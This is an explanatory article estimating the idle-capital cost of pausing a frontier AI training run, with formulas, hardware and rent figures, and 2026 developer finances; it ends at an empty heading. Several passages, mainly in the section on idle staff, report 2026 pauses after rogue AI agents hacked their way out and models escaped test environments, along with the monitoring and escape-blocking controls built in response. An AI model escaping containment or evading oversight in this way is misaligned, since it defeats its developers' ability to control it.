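# The idle-capital cost of pausing a frontier AI training run

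## What a training pause stops and what must still be paid

In a training pause, an AI developer temporarily stops training a model, usually over a safety concern. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training work in 2026. The equipment used for such work costs tens of billions of dollars, and most of the payments on it are due whether or not it is in use. The idle-capital cost of a pause is the value a developer loses because this equipment sits idle or does less useful work until training resumes. Two people using the same prices can reach estimates that differ tenfold for the same pause, because they count different things as lost.

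### How a run stops and starts again

Developers produce their most capable models in frontier training runs, which occupy tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, are built for AI computation and include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A cluster is a set of accelerators networked to work on one job, together with their servers, building, power and cooling.

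In pretraining, the first stage, the training software feeds the model vast amounts of text and other data in batches, and the model predicts each next piece. After each batch, the software measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output) in the direction that reduces the error. Because the accelerators have to combine their results before the next batch can begin, pretraining needs expensive networking, and one broken machine can hold up the whole job.

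The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computing at this stage goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, or running a trained model, and it is nearly the same work as answering a customer's question. Accelerators that were generating attempts can therefore move to paid work with fairly little rearrangement, which matters a good deal for pricing their idle time.

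Both stages can stop quickly and lose little work, because the software regularly saves a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint is a copy of the run that holds the parameters, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter, and the run's position in the data. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint takes up roughly 10 to 15 terabytes, which costs very little to store compared with the price of a cluster.

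Developers save checkpoints during training because hardware at this scale fails often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours, yet the cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. A planned stop loses less work than a crash because the operators can save a checkpoint first. In reinforcement learning they may still have to discard some half-finished attempts, and after a long stop they will need time to test the machines and reload everything. These losses are small compared with the cost of leaving accelerators idle for weeks. If the developer decides that the checkpoint is too dangerous to continue from and deletes it, the money spent on the run so far is lost, but that is a cost of cancelling the run rather than pausing it.

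### Pause triggers

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance or judged at the time, under which a developer says it will stop training until safeguards are in place. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained one. It defined a "Critical" level of capability for AI self-improvement as, roughly, the ability to carry out AI research without human help. One sign of this was a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On reaching that level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Developers often rewrite these documents, so the clause is useful as an example of a pause trigger but may no longer be OpenAI's rule.

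Two features of that clause affect the cost of a pause. It covered the development of models but did not require OpenAI to stop serving existing ones, so a large part of the company's computing could continue. It also set no end date. A developer that stops under such a rule does not know at the start whether the halt will last a week or half a year, which makes it difficult to promise the spare accelerators to anyone else.

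### Who owns the computing

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns most of the clusters on which it trains its Gemini models, but it also rents capacity. In July 2026 its managers warned that adding third-party cloud capacity at a higher cost would reduce profit margins (S&P Global, 2026). At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations and leases that had yet to begin, according to company figures quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* on the blog Platformonomics (Fitzgerald, 2026).

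OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to at least $44.9 billion of Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033 regardless of how much it uses, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. Some companies that own data centres also rely on other companies' capacity. Microsoft depends on capacity from third parties, and late deliveries of it held down the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026. Meta builds data centres on a huge scale, but Amazon (2026) lists it with OpenAI among the customers that signed new cloud agreements that quarter.

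Developers can also lease through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one transaction, which borrows money, buys chips or buildings and leases them out. Meta's data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas have a similar structure, in which Meta owns 20% and will be the tenant. According to Fitzgerald, Meta has agreed to invest about $8 billion, 20% of an expected $41 billion, and will then pay to lease the Louisiana site from 2029 and the Texas site from 2028. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so. Fitzgerald does not know whether Meta's share will appear in its reported capital spending or elsewhere on its balance sheet.

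### What the largest builders spend

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. Four companies dominate this spending in AI. The 2025 figures below come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an earlier instalment of Fitzgerald's tally, and the 2026 figures are the companies' own guidance as of October.

| Company | 2025, $ billion | 2026 guidance, $ billion |
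|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 416.4 | 720–740 |

The planned increase is 73–78% in one year, on top of 2025 growth of 56% at Microsoft to 84% at Meta, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The planned increase is close to the longer trend of 72% a year, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated by fitting a curve to the combined spending of the big cloud and data centre builders from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 unless something slows the market.

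The 2026 guidance is solid in that it comes from the companies' executives, but the 2025 total is less certain. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bloomberg calculation of $359 billion for the same four companies, which is $57 billion lower. For Amazon alone, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives $128 billion, while Platformonomics gives $134.7 billion.

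Much of this is probably a matter of definition, since companies count different things, as R&D World points out in *Data Infrastructure*. Meta (2026) includes the principal it pays on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Amazon, in its statement of free cash flow, subtracts what it receives from equipment sales and incentives. A count that includes leases is more useful for estimating the cost of a pause, because an idle leased machine costs money just as an idle purchased one does.

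Dividing $730 billion by 365 gives $2 billion, but that figure does not measure the daily cost of a pause. Amazon's total also pays for robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes, and the companies do not disclose exactly how much goes to AI. A large part of the equipment serves customers and never trains a frontier model. The spending also buys assets that last for years. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have a useful life of six years, so Alphabet spreads their cost over that period in its accounts. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. The totals do show how much equipment is arriving that somebody will have to pay for, whether or not it is in use.

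### Which bills stop

Pausing a training run mainly saves electricity, because idle accelerators draw far less power than fully loaded ones and need less cooling. They still draw some power, however, and a power contract may set a minimum charge. When a developer reserves computing from a cloud company, the cloud company usually keeps the saving, because the reservation price usually includes electricity. If the developer rents computing by the hour without a commitment, the charges stop as soon as it returns the machines. The electricity saved and the rental charges that stop make up the avoidable cost of training.

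Nearly everything else must still be paid for or recorded during a pause. A tenant owes rent on the capacity it has reserved. An owner still records depreciation, the yearly share of the equipment's original cost, although recording it uses no cash. Interest and loan repayments remain due on the usual dates, and the site still needs guards, technicians and insurance. These costs plus electricity make up the full daily charge, which is everything a cluster costs its owner or tenant per day, whether or not it is used. The charge excludes research staff salaries, which also continue through a pause but are not a computing cost.

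Two terms from economics help determine whether a bill that continues during a pause is a cost of the pause. A sunk cost is money already spent or committed that no present decision can recover. The purchase price of an accelerator is sunk once the developer has paid it, apart from any resale value. Next month's rent under a contract with no exit is also sunk, because the developer would owe it with or without a pause. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. If a cluster is switched off for a fortnight when it would have been training a model, the opportunity cost is what that fortnight of computing was worth to the developer, which may be more or less than the rent.

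### The formula

A short formula brings these pieces together:

**net idle loss = C × s × (1 − r) × T**

C is the developer's daily computing cost across all its clusters. The stopped share, s, is the fraction of that computing the pause halts. The redeployment share, r, is the fraction of the stopped computing's value that the developer recovers by giving it other work or renting it to others. T is the length of the pause in days, including the time spent restarting the machines. The developer then subtracts any savings on electricity. The formula simplifies by valuing a day of computing at its cost, since a developer presumably starts a frontier run only if it expects the run to be worth more than that.

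In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a developer with a computing bill of $100 million a day halts 30% of its computing for 14 days. The halted computing costs $30 million a day, or $420 million over the pause. If other work recovers half of its value, the net idle loss is $210 million. If shutting down the unused machines also saves $1 million of electricity a day, the loss falls to $196 million. Before electricity savings, the loss would be $420 million if nothing were recovered and $42 million if 90% were.

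Of the four inputs, r is the hardest to estimate. It measures value, and a cluster can be fully busy on work worth half as much as the training it replaced. It also changes during a pause, since engineers may have nothing else ready to run on the first day but may have filled most of the machines by the second week. Renting spare accelerators to outside buyers can help, but only if the developer's contracts and security rules allow it. Such buyers exist, at least in principle, since Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, as Herrera reported.

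A pause can also delay a model's release and the revenue from it, and it can let a rival catch up. These losses may well be larger than the net idle loss. They would arise even if every accelerator were given equally valuable work as soon as the pause began, and the formula does not include them.

Most disagreement about the cost of idle time is about the value of r. Counting the whole cost of the cluster against a pause assumes that r is zero, while people who think pauses are cheap expect it to be close to one. Whatever the value of r, a developer may still run short of cash, even if it has lost little of value, because it must pay lenders and landlords on fixed dates.

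## The case that an idle cluster costs its full daily charge

The simplest way to price a pause is to multiply the cluster's daily cost by the number of days it did no training. The chips lose value every day, interest builds up on the money that bought them, and the site needs power and staff. A developer that trains nothing on Tuesday still pays Tuesday's full charge, and it can't save the unused computing time for Wednesday.

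This argument works better for AI chips than for most machines, because leaving them idle does little to preserve their value. A lorry wears out largely with mileage, so a week in the yard costs its owner fairly little. An AI chip loses value mainly because better chips come on the market, which happens whether or not the old one is running. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) checked whether breakdowns mattered as well. During the training of BLOOM, an open language model, one or two chips failed each week in a cluster of 384. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the expected life would have been 3.7 years, and Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty. They concluded that failures cost little compared with the progress of hardware. So a two-week pause uses up two weeks of the time in which a cluster is competitive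 and adds almost no useful life at the end.

### From one chip to a whole rack

Dean Lee gave a short version of the calculation in September 2026. It starts from the usual formula for depreciation:

**daily depreciation = (price − resale value) ÷ useful life in days**

A chip that costs $35,000 and is worth nothing after 36 months loses about $32 of value a day, or $24 a day if the decline takes 48 months. A cluster of 50,000 such chips therefore loses $1.2–1.6 million a day.

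Lee's arithmetic is right, but the result is too low as a full daily charge because it covers only the chips. It leaves out the rest of the cluster, interest, electricity and maintenance. It also leaves out any resale value the chips have after four years, which would lower the charge because they would have lost less than their full price.

A better starting point is the price of a complete rack. Nvidia sells its recent accelerators in racks of 72, called NVL72. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, puts the GB300 version at about $4 million and the newer VR200, which holds Nvidia's Rubin chips, at about $7.8 million, according to the hardware news site Tom's Hardware. That is $56,000 per accelerator for the GB300 and $108,000 for the VR200. Assuming no resale value after Lee's 36 to 48 months, 50,000 accelerators lose $1.9–2.5 million in value a day in GB300 racks and $3.7–4.9 million in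 VR200 racks. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 for each Rubin chip, so the 72 chips make up about half the cost of a VR200 rack. Memory accounts for around a quarter.

These prices are estimates that differ a good deal, so any idle cost based on them is approximate. A Tom's Hardware source put a GB300 rack at $6–6.5 million, well above Morgan Stanley's figure, and a VR200 rack at $5–7 million, below Morgan Stanley's figure. The same source warned that many quoted prices leave out a proper warranty. The highest estimate, $9.1 million for a Rubin rack, comes from the research firm Bernstein, as reported by Zafar in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Installation adds to the purchase price. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a guide from the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts a deployed rack at closer to $5.7 million, before the building, the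 core network and storage.

### The charge, item by item

The full accounting below assumes a cluster of Lee's 50,000 chips, in racks of the GB200 and GB300 generation. Each chip and its share of the server draw close to 2 kilowatts at full load, so the servers need roughly 100 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, construction and electrical equipment. For 100 megawatts, that is $3 billion for hardware and $1.4 billion for the site. The hardware comes to $60,000 per chip, which is close to Morgan Stanley's GB300 price plus some networking. At Lee's figure of $35,000 per chip, the chips account for $1.75 billion and the remaining server parts and networking for $1.25 billion.

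| Item | Formula for one day | Inputs | $ million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | (price − resale value) ÷ useful life in days | $1.75 billion, no resale value, 4 years | 1.20 |
| Other server parts and networking | Same as for chips | $1.25 billion, no resale value, 4 years | 0.86 |
| Building, land, power and cooling equipment | Same as for chips | $1.4 billion, no resale value, 20 years | 0.19 |
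| Interest | money tied up × yearly rate ÷ 365 | $4.4 billion at 7% | 0.84 |
| Electricity | server power × average load × overhead × 24 hours × price | 100,000 kW × 75% × 1.1 × 24 × $0.092 | 0.18 |
| Maintenance and site staff | yearly cost ÷ 365 | About $146 million | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 3.67 |

The total is $3.7 million a day, or about $73 per chip, which is two to three times Lee's figure. A 14-day pause would cost $51 million by this method.

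The four-year hardware life is Lee's upper figure, and people in the industry dispute it. A six-year life would lower the total to about $3.0 million. If the hardware were still worth a fifth of its price after four years, the total would be $3.3 million. The 20-year life of the site is a rough average, since the site includes both cooling equipment that wears out and land that doesn't.

The 7% interest rate is an assumption. A company that bought the cluster with its own cash pays no interest, but it gave up whatever return that cash could have earned, so the daily charge should include this cost either way. Interest is highest when the cluster is new and falls as the owner repays the loan. Including the loan repayments as well would count the price of the hardware twice, because it is already covered by depreciation.

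Maintenance is the least certain figure. Wing VC puts the yearly running costs of a rack at $240,000–410,000, depending partly on the price of electricity. For the 694 racks here, that comes to $0.46–0.78 million a day, and subtracting electricity leaves roughly $0.3–0.6 million for maintenance. The Bernstein analyst Rasgon, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, calls labour costs negligible because such sites need so few people.

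### The electricity that a pause saves

Electricity, the main saving in a pause, is only 5% of the charge. The formula in the table comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated that GPUs in training draw about 75% of their rated power on average and that cooling and power distribution add 10% at the big cloud companies' sites. The price of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour is the US industrial average for June 2026, which Wing VC took from the government's energy statistics. Rasgon's assumptions are less favourable to this case. Rasgon calculates that a gigawatt site running at full power uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the same assumptions, this cluster's electricity bill would double to $0.36 million a day.

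A pause saves less than the full electricity bill unless the operators switch everything off. Epoch AI divides a data centre's power into nested layers, from the inside out: the GPUs, the rest of the server, network switches and management machines, and finally cooling, lighting and losses. The switches and lights stay on through a pause. If an idle cluster draws a quarter of the power of a working one, the saving is about $137,000 a day, or $1.9 million over 14 days, against a charge of $51 million. Even a complete shutdown would save only $2.5 million. Ignoring these savings and counting the full daily charge therefore introduces a small error.

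### How Epoch AI priced training runs

Most published figures for the cost of training a model descend from the method of Cottier and colleagues, which they developed mainly at Epoch AI. Their question was how much of a cluster's value a training run uses up. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer GPUs improve in performance per dollar, which they put at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. In plainer terms, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after each year. For a run of ordinary length, this gives:

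**hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value, measured at its starting value. On this curve, Lee's $35,000 chip loses $31 a day when new, $22 a day after a year and $12 a day after three years. Straight-line depreciation, used in the ledger above, charges the same amount every day until the depreciation period ends. The case for the full daily charge is therefore strongest for the newest clusters, where developers also tend to train their biggest models. New hardware loses about 1.2% of its value during a 14-day pause.

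Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and electricity. Quoting the purchase price as the cost of a halted run would overstate that cost many times over.

Across the frontier models studied, AI chips made up 44% of the hardware and electricity cost on average. Other server parts and the manufacturer's markup made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. Electricity is 8% of the same costs in the ledger above, so the split between hardware and electricity has changed little.

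They also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and failed attempts, of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B). Research staff, including their stock, made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–64% and electricity 2–6%. The staff share was highest for Gemini Ultra, at 49%, because Google gets its own TPUs cheaply and listed 941 contributors. They thought this share was unusually high.

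The method leaves out financing, the building, maintenance and data centre personnel, which together make up 39% of the ledger above. Cottier and colleagues considered their cost estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four. One of their checks suggests an underestimate. Their hardware method gave $0.7 million for OPT-175B, while Meta's training log recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million for the run.

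Later estimates have filled some of the gaps. Epoch AI now prices data centres item by item. It takes server and networking costs from estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and construction costs from an index of building costs in the main US markets, adding 7–10% for liquid cooling. It also counts electrical substations and water. About a third of the capital cost lies outside the computing hardware, but the site lasts so much longer than the chips that it accounts for only 5% of the daily charge in the ledger.

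Chip prices have changed more. Cottier and colleagues list an Nvidia A100, the chip of the GPT-4 era, at $15,000 in 2020, while Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin at $55,000. A Rubin does far more work, but pausing a cluster with the same number of chips now idles much more capital.

### What idle staff cost

A full count of the pause's costs would also include research staff, though their pay is not part of the cluster's charge. The daily staff cost is the number of people affected, times their daily pay, times the share of their working time that the pause wastes.

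Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to company filings cited in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). This implies about 5,300 employees and roughly $3,500 per person per calendar day. If a pause left 500 of them with nothing useful to do for 14 days, the wasted pay would be $24 million, or almost half the charge for the 50,000-chip cluster. The figure of 500 is invented, and researchers on a frontier run may well earn more than the company average.

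Much of that pay is stock. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations, it made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue. If those were the only adjustments, stock-based pay came to about $1.1 billion, close to two thirds of the compensation bill, and the cash cost of the 500 idle people would be closer to $9 million than $24 million. The rest is still a cost, since shareholders give up part of the company for work that did not happen, but it uses no cash. The donation charges, which are larger than the whole quarter's compensation, should be left out of a payroll estimate because they don't depend on whether anyone is working.

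Anthropic's $1.7 billion payroll was just under 10% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses, far below the 29–49% that Cottier and colleagues found for research staff. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's expenses include the cost of serving customers and its payroll includes salespeople. But it suggests that idle staff are a much smaller worry than idle machines at a large developer today.

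Staff may not be idle during a safety pause, because the pause creates work, such as making it harder for a model to break out of the systems it trains in. Both companies that paused in 2026 had a lot of this work to do. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes, while Anthropic built a system that blocks escape attempts and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its clusters. If the developer would have had to pay for this work eventually, the staff's pay during the pause is not wasted.

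Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. At the company's average pay they cost about $0.5 million a day, but this isn't a cost of the pause, because the move began in April 2026 and the pause followed incidents that came to light in late July. The move shows that a developer can shift engineers to security in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the people who run the training, since these were product engineers, and a specialist in pretraining may be a mediocre network engineer. A pause probably wastes some of the value of the training staff's time, but nowhere near all of it.

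### Rent already contains the owner's costs

The ledger above is for a cluster's owner, whereas a tenant's only large cost is the rent. Adding the two together would count the same costs twice, because the owner pays for depreciation, interest, electricity and repairs out of the rent and keeps the rest as profit. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that cloud companies charge a flat rate per chip-hour that includes energy and networking.

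Suppose a developer rents the 50,000-chip cluster for $5 million a day and pauses its training run. The developer still pays the $5 million, and the owner loses nothing because the rent covers its $3.7 million in daily depreciation, interest and power. Adding the two figures to get $8.7 million a day would count the owner's costs twice. This mistake is easy to make with AI companies because the chips may belong to a special purpose vehicle that leases them to a cloud company, which then rents them to the developer, and each of the three can show a real bill for the same idle machines.

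For a developer that rents its cluster, the loss is the rent. For a developer that owns its cluster, and for the economy as a whole, the loss is the owner's costs in the table. The remaining $1.3 million of rent isn't a loss to the economy because it only moves from one company to another.

Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as their hardware method. Some of that gap comes from costs the hardware method left out, rather than from profit. In the ledger above, hardware depreciation and electricity come to $2.2 million a day, and adding the building, interest and maintenance raises the total by 64%. If the proportions were similar for the clusters they studied, the omitted costs would explain more than half of the gap.

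## The case that only lost use of the chips counts

Nearly every cost listed for the 50,000-chip cluster would be the same if the training run had continued. Under standard cost reasoning, the cost of a decision includes only what the decision changes. By that test, most of the $3.7 million a day is not a cost of pausing, and the developer loses only the value of the computing it gives up.

### What a pause changes

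Pausing a training run for two weeks barely changes a developer's bills, but it changes what the accelerators produce. The developer gives up two weeks of progress on a new model and gets the results of whatever else the accelerators do in that time. The cost of the pause is the value of the lost progress, minus the value of the other work and the electricity saved. If the other work is worth nearly as much as the training, the cost is close to zero.

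Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays as the three companies deliver the capacity. A two-week pause would not change the total, so none of it is a cost of the pause.

The argument works only for rent that the developer has already committed to pay, because rent isn't sunk until the contract is signed. If a developer expects its safety rules to halt training for a month every year and still rents enough capacity for 12 months of training, the extra month's rent is a cost of having those rules. An estimate of the cost of a single unexpected pause can therefore leave out the rent, but an estimate for a rule that will cause regular pauses should include it.

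### What a spare accelerator-hour is worth

A spare accelerator-hour is worth whatever the developer can get for it in the time available. That may be the rental price, if someone will rent the machine, or the value of the best job the developer had waiting.

In August 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the price of computing at $10–15 million per megawatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). If that is a yearly price, it comes to $2.7–4.1 million a day for the 100-megawatt cluster, or $2.28–3.42 per accelerator-hour. The owner's cost of $3.7 million a day is within this range. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* has lower prices, equivalent to $1.84–2.18 per accelerator-hour, in an example with 4,096 GPUs. All these figures are rough because, as BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* points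 out, large customers negotiate their own deals and rarely pay list prices.

Computing can be worth far more than its rent to a developer with customers waiting. According to Patel, Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the 100-megawatt cluster would bring in $13.7 million a day, about four times its rent.

Anthropic's accounts provide similar evidence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. If the share was similar in the second quarter, each dollar of computing used for customers brought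 in more than $6 on average. Extra customers may bring in less, especially if Anthropic has to cut prices to attract them.

If serving customers pays this well, developers presumably train models because they expect a better model to bring in even more later. So a developer that moves a training cluster to customer work during a pause may report higher profits that quarter and still be worse off.

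How much value the developer recovers also depends on how much computing it stops. If a pause frees 5% of its accelerators, they can run the jobs that narrowly missed getting computing time before, which are worth nearly as much as the jobs that got it. If the pause frees 60%, the developer also has to run jobs of much lower priority, which are worth less. In the formula, the redeployment share r therefore tends to fall as the stopped share s rises.

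### How scarce computing is

Most of the evidence from late 2026 suggests that computing capacity is scarce. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, reported by Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. These figures overstate the shortage of chips because the question also covered the allowances in customers' subscription plans.

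Anthropic's own purchases are better evidence. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, the company buys short-term computing at a higher price, and it spent $5.0 billion on this in one quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). That is about $55 million a day. A paused training cluster could do some of this work, and Anthropic would save money if it could then return the short-term machines.

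Several analysts expect the shortage to last. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that a crunch is likely near if current trends continue, especially for AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Thompson (2026) argues in *Frontier Overhangs* that agents use so much computing that the industry needs all the capacity it is building, and thinks slower model progress would suit the leading developers commercially. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that if new capacity arrives late, Anthropic must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer computing elsewhere.

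There are also warnings of a glut. The research firm Gartner expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing commitments are fixed. But Gartner's forecast is about whether the spending will pay for itself by 2030, and machines that are fully booked today can still turn out to be a poor investment.

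A glut of machines would have mixed effects on the cost of a pause, because spare machines would be harder to rent out but the developer could make up the lost training cheaply by renting extra ones afterwards. In a shortage, spare machine hours are easy to sell but expensive to replace.

### Moving the chips to other work

The accelerators that train models can also serve customers. To answer a question, an accelerator first processes the user's text, which takes mostly arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, at a speed that depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory. Specialised chips can handle some of this work more cheaply, but the general-purpose GPUs in training clusters can do all of it.

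Much of the money spent on a training cluster's network is wasted when the cluster serves customers. Pretraining needs the network to link the whole cluster, but a model answering questions may need only a rack or less.

On the other hand, broken machines disrupt serving less than training. When a serving machine fails, the software can send its requests to another, while a training job may have to stop and go back to its last checkpoint. SemiAnalysis' calculator puts the loss from failures and spare machines at 13.5% of a training cluster's computing with the better providers and 28% with a weaker one. A cluster that switches to customer work should recover some of that loss.

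Software is a bigger obstacle, because developers adapt their models to particular chips. Patel says in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek shaped part of its model around Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that Google's TPUs struggle to run it. If a developer pauses a run on one kind of chip and serves customers with a model that runs on another, engineers may need weeks to get that model running on the idle chips.

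Anthropic has partly solved this problem. Forlini reports that the company has built a system, described in its filing as a "proprietary orchestration layer", that decides which work runs on which chips across several cloud companies. It covers Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. During a pause, such a system could move jobs between clusters until the free accelerators had suitable work. It took years of heavy investment to build, so a smaller developer probably couldn't copy it quickly. Anthropic built it to hold down costs and depend less on any one supplier, and it is unclear how quickly the system could refill a large stopped cluster.

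Security can also slow the move. A training cluster may hold an unreleased model and have very limited internet access, while a cluster that serves customers has to exchange data with the outside world constantly. If the pause began because a model escaped its test environment, the developer will want to transfer the checkpoint elsewhere and check the machines before connecting them to anything.

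The purpose of the pause also limits what the developer can run on the accelerators. The most valuable substitute for a halted run may be another run, or experiments for the next model, but that work could bring the same danger closer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable, even if that research also helps safety. A developer that followed this rule would probably recover less value than one that started a different run.

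Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical developer that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety measures and other research take most of the rest. Idle computing, which includes spare machines and new racks that have not started work, stays at 7%. The example shows that a developer could slow its research a great deal without switching off more machines. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also expects to divide its computing differently if developers agree to slow down together.

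### Renting the chips to someone else

A developer can rent out computing while it trains. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in May 2026 and had agreed to provide capacity there and at the older Colossus site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Security concerns evidently did not rule out sharing a site.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the SpaceX deal as a way to make money from dormant capacity, but that capacity had not been freed by a paused run. The contract runs to May 2029, and SpaceX phased in the capacity over May and June. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Such an arrangement would be far too slow for a two-week pause, and risky for a developer that wanted its machines back as soon as the safety problem was fixed.

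The new tenant's setup costs are another obstacle. In SemiAnalysis' example, setting up on 4,096 GPUs costs about half a month's rent with two of the three types of provider and nothing extra with the best one. Paying this would roughly double the cost of a two-week rental, so the tenant would want a very large discount.

A developer that rents computing capacity may not be allowed to resell it. Cloud companies' standard terms often restrict resale, although large customers negotiate their own contracts. The developer can avoid this problem by using the machines to serve its own customers, because it is then selling access to its model rather than to the machines. Developers with many customers of their own are therefore best able to recover value during a short pause.

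A developer without a popular model could serve someone else's. Patel says anyone can rent a GB300 rack, download the weights of Kimi, a Chinese open model, offer it through an online marketplace and earn more than the computing costs. This may be true for a few racks, but a developer that suddenly did it with 694 would probably have to cut its prices sharply to find enough users.

### How quickly customers can fill a cluster

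Freeing a training cluster does not immediately increase customer demand. Demand also varies through the day, so a company that serves customers always has some unused capacity. Selling the accelerators would bring in cash, but the developer might struggle to buy new ones when it wanted to resume. It could run extra experiments to keep the machines busy, but some might hardly be worth doing.

This objection was stronger in the GPT-4 era. Inference now accounts for about two thirds of all AI computing, up from a third in 2023, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). More than half of the machines at CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, now do inference. Activant is an investment firm, so it has some interest in presenting this market as large and growing. The shift seems less complete at the leading developers, since most of Anthropic's computing still goes to research.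 But some of that research is inference, because reinforcement learning uses so much of it.

The size of the cluster matters a lot here. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, in March 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic needed about four gigawatts of extra inference capacity over the next ten months to keep up with its revenue growth. At that pace, its customers would need another 100 megawatts about every eight days, so they could fill the example cluster fairly quickly.

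If a pause covered the whole company, though, customers might take months to use all the freed computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of the company's computing serves customers and their use grows as fast as revenue, they would need about two months to grow into another 10% of the company's computing, and about nine months to grow into all the research computing. Unmet demand would shorten these times, and new machines already on order would lengthen them.

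### An example with three values of r

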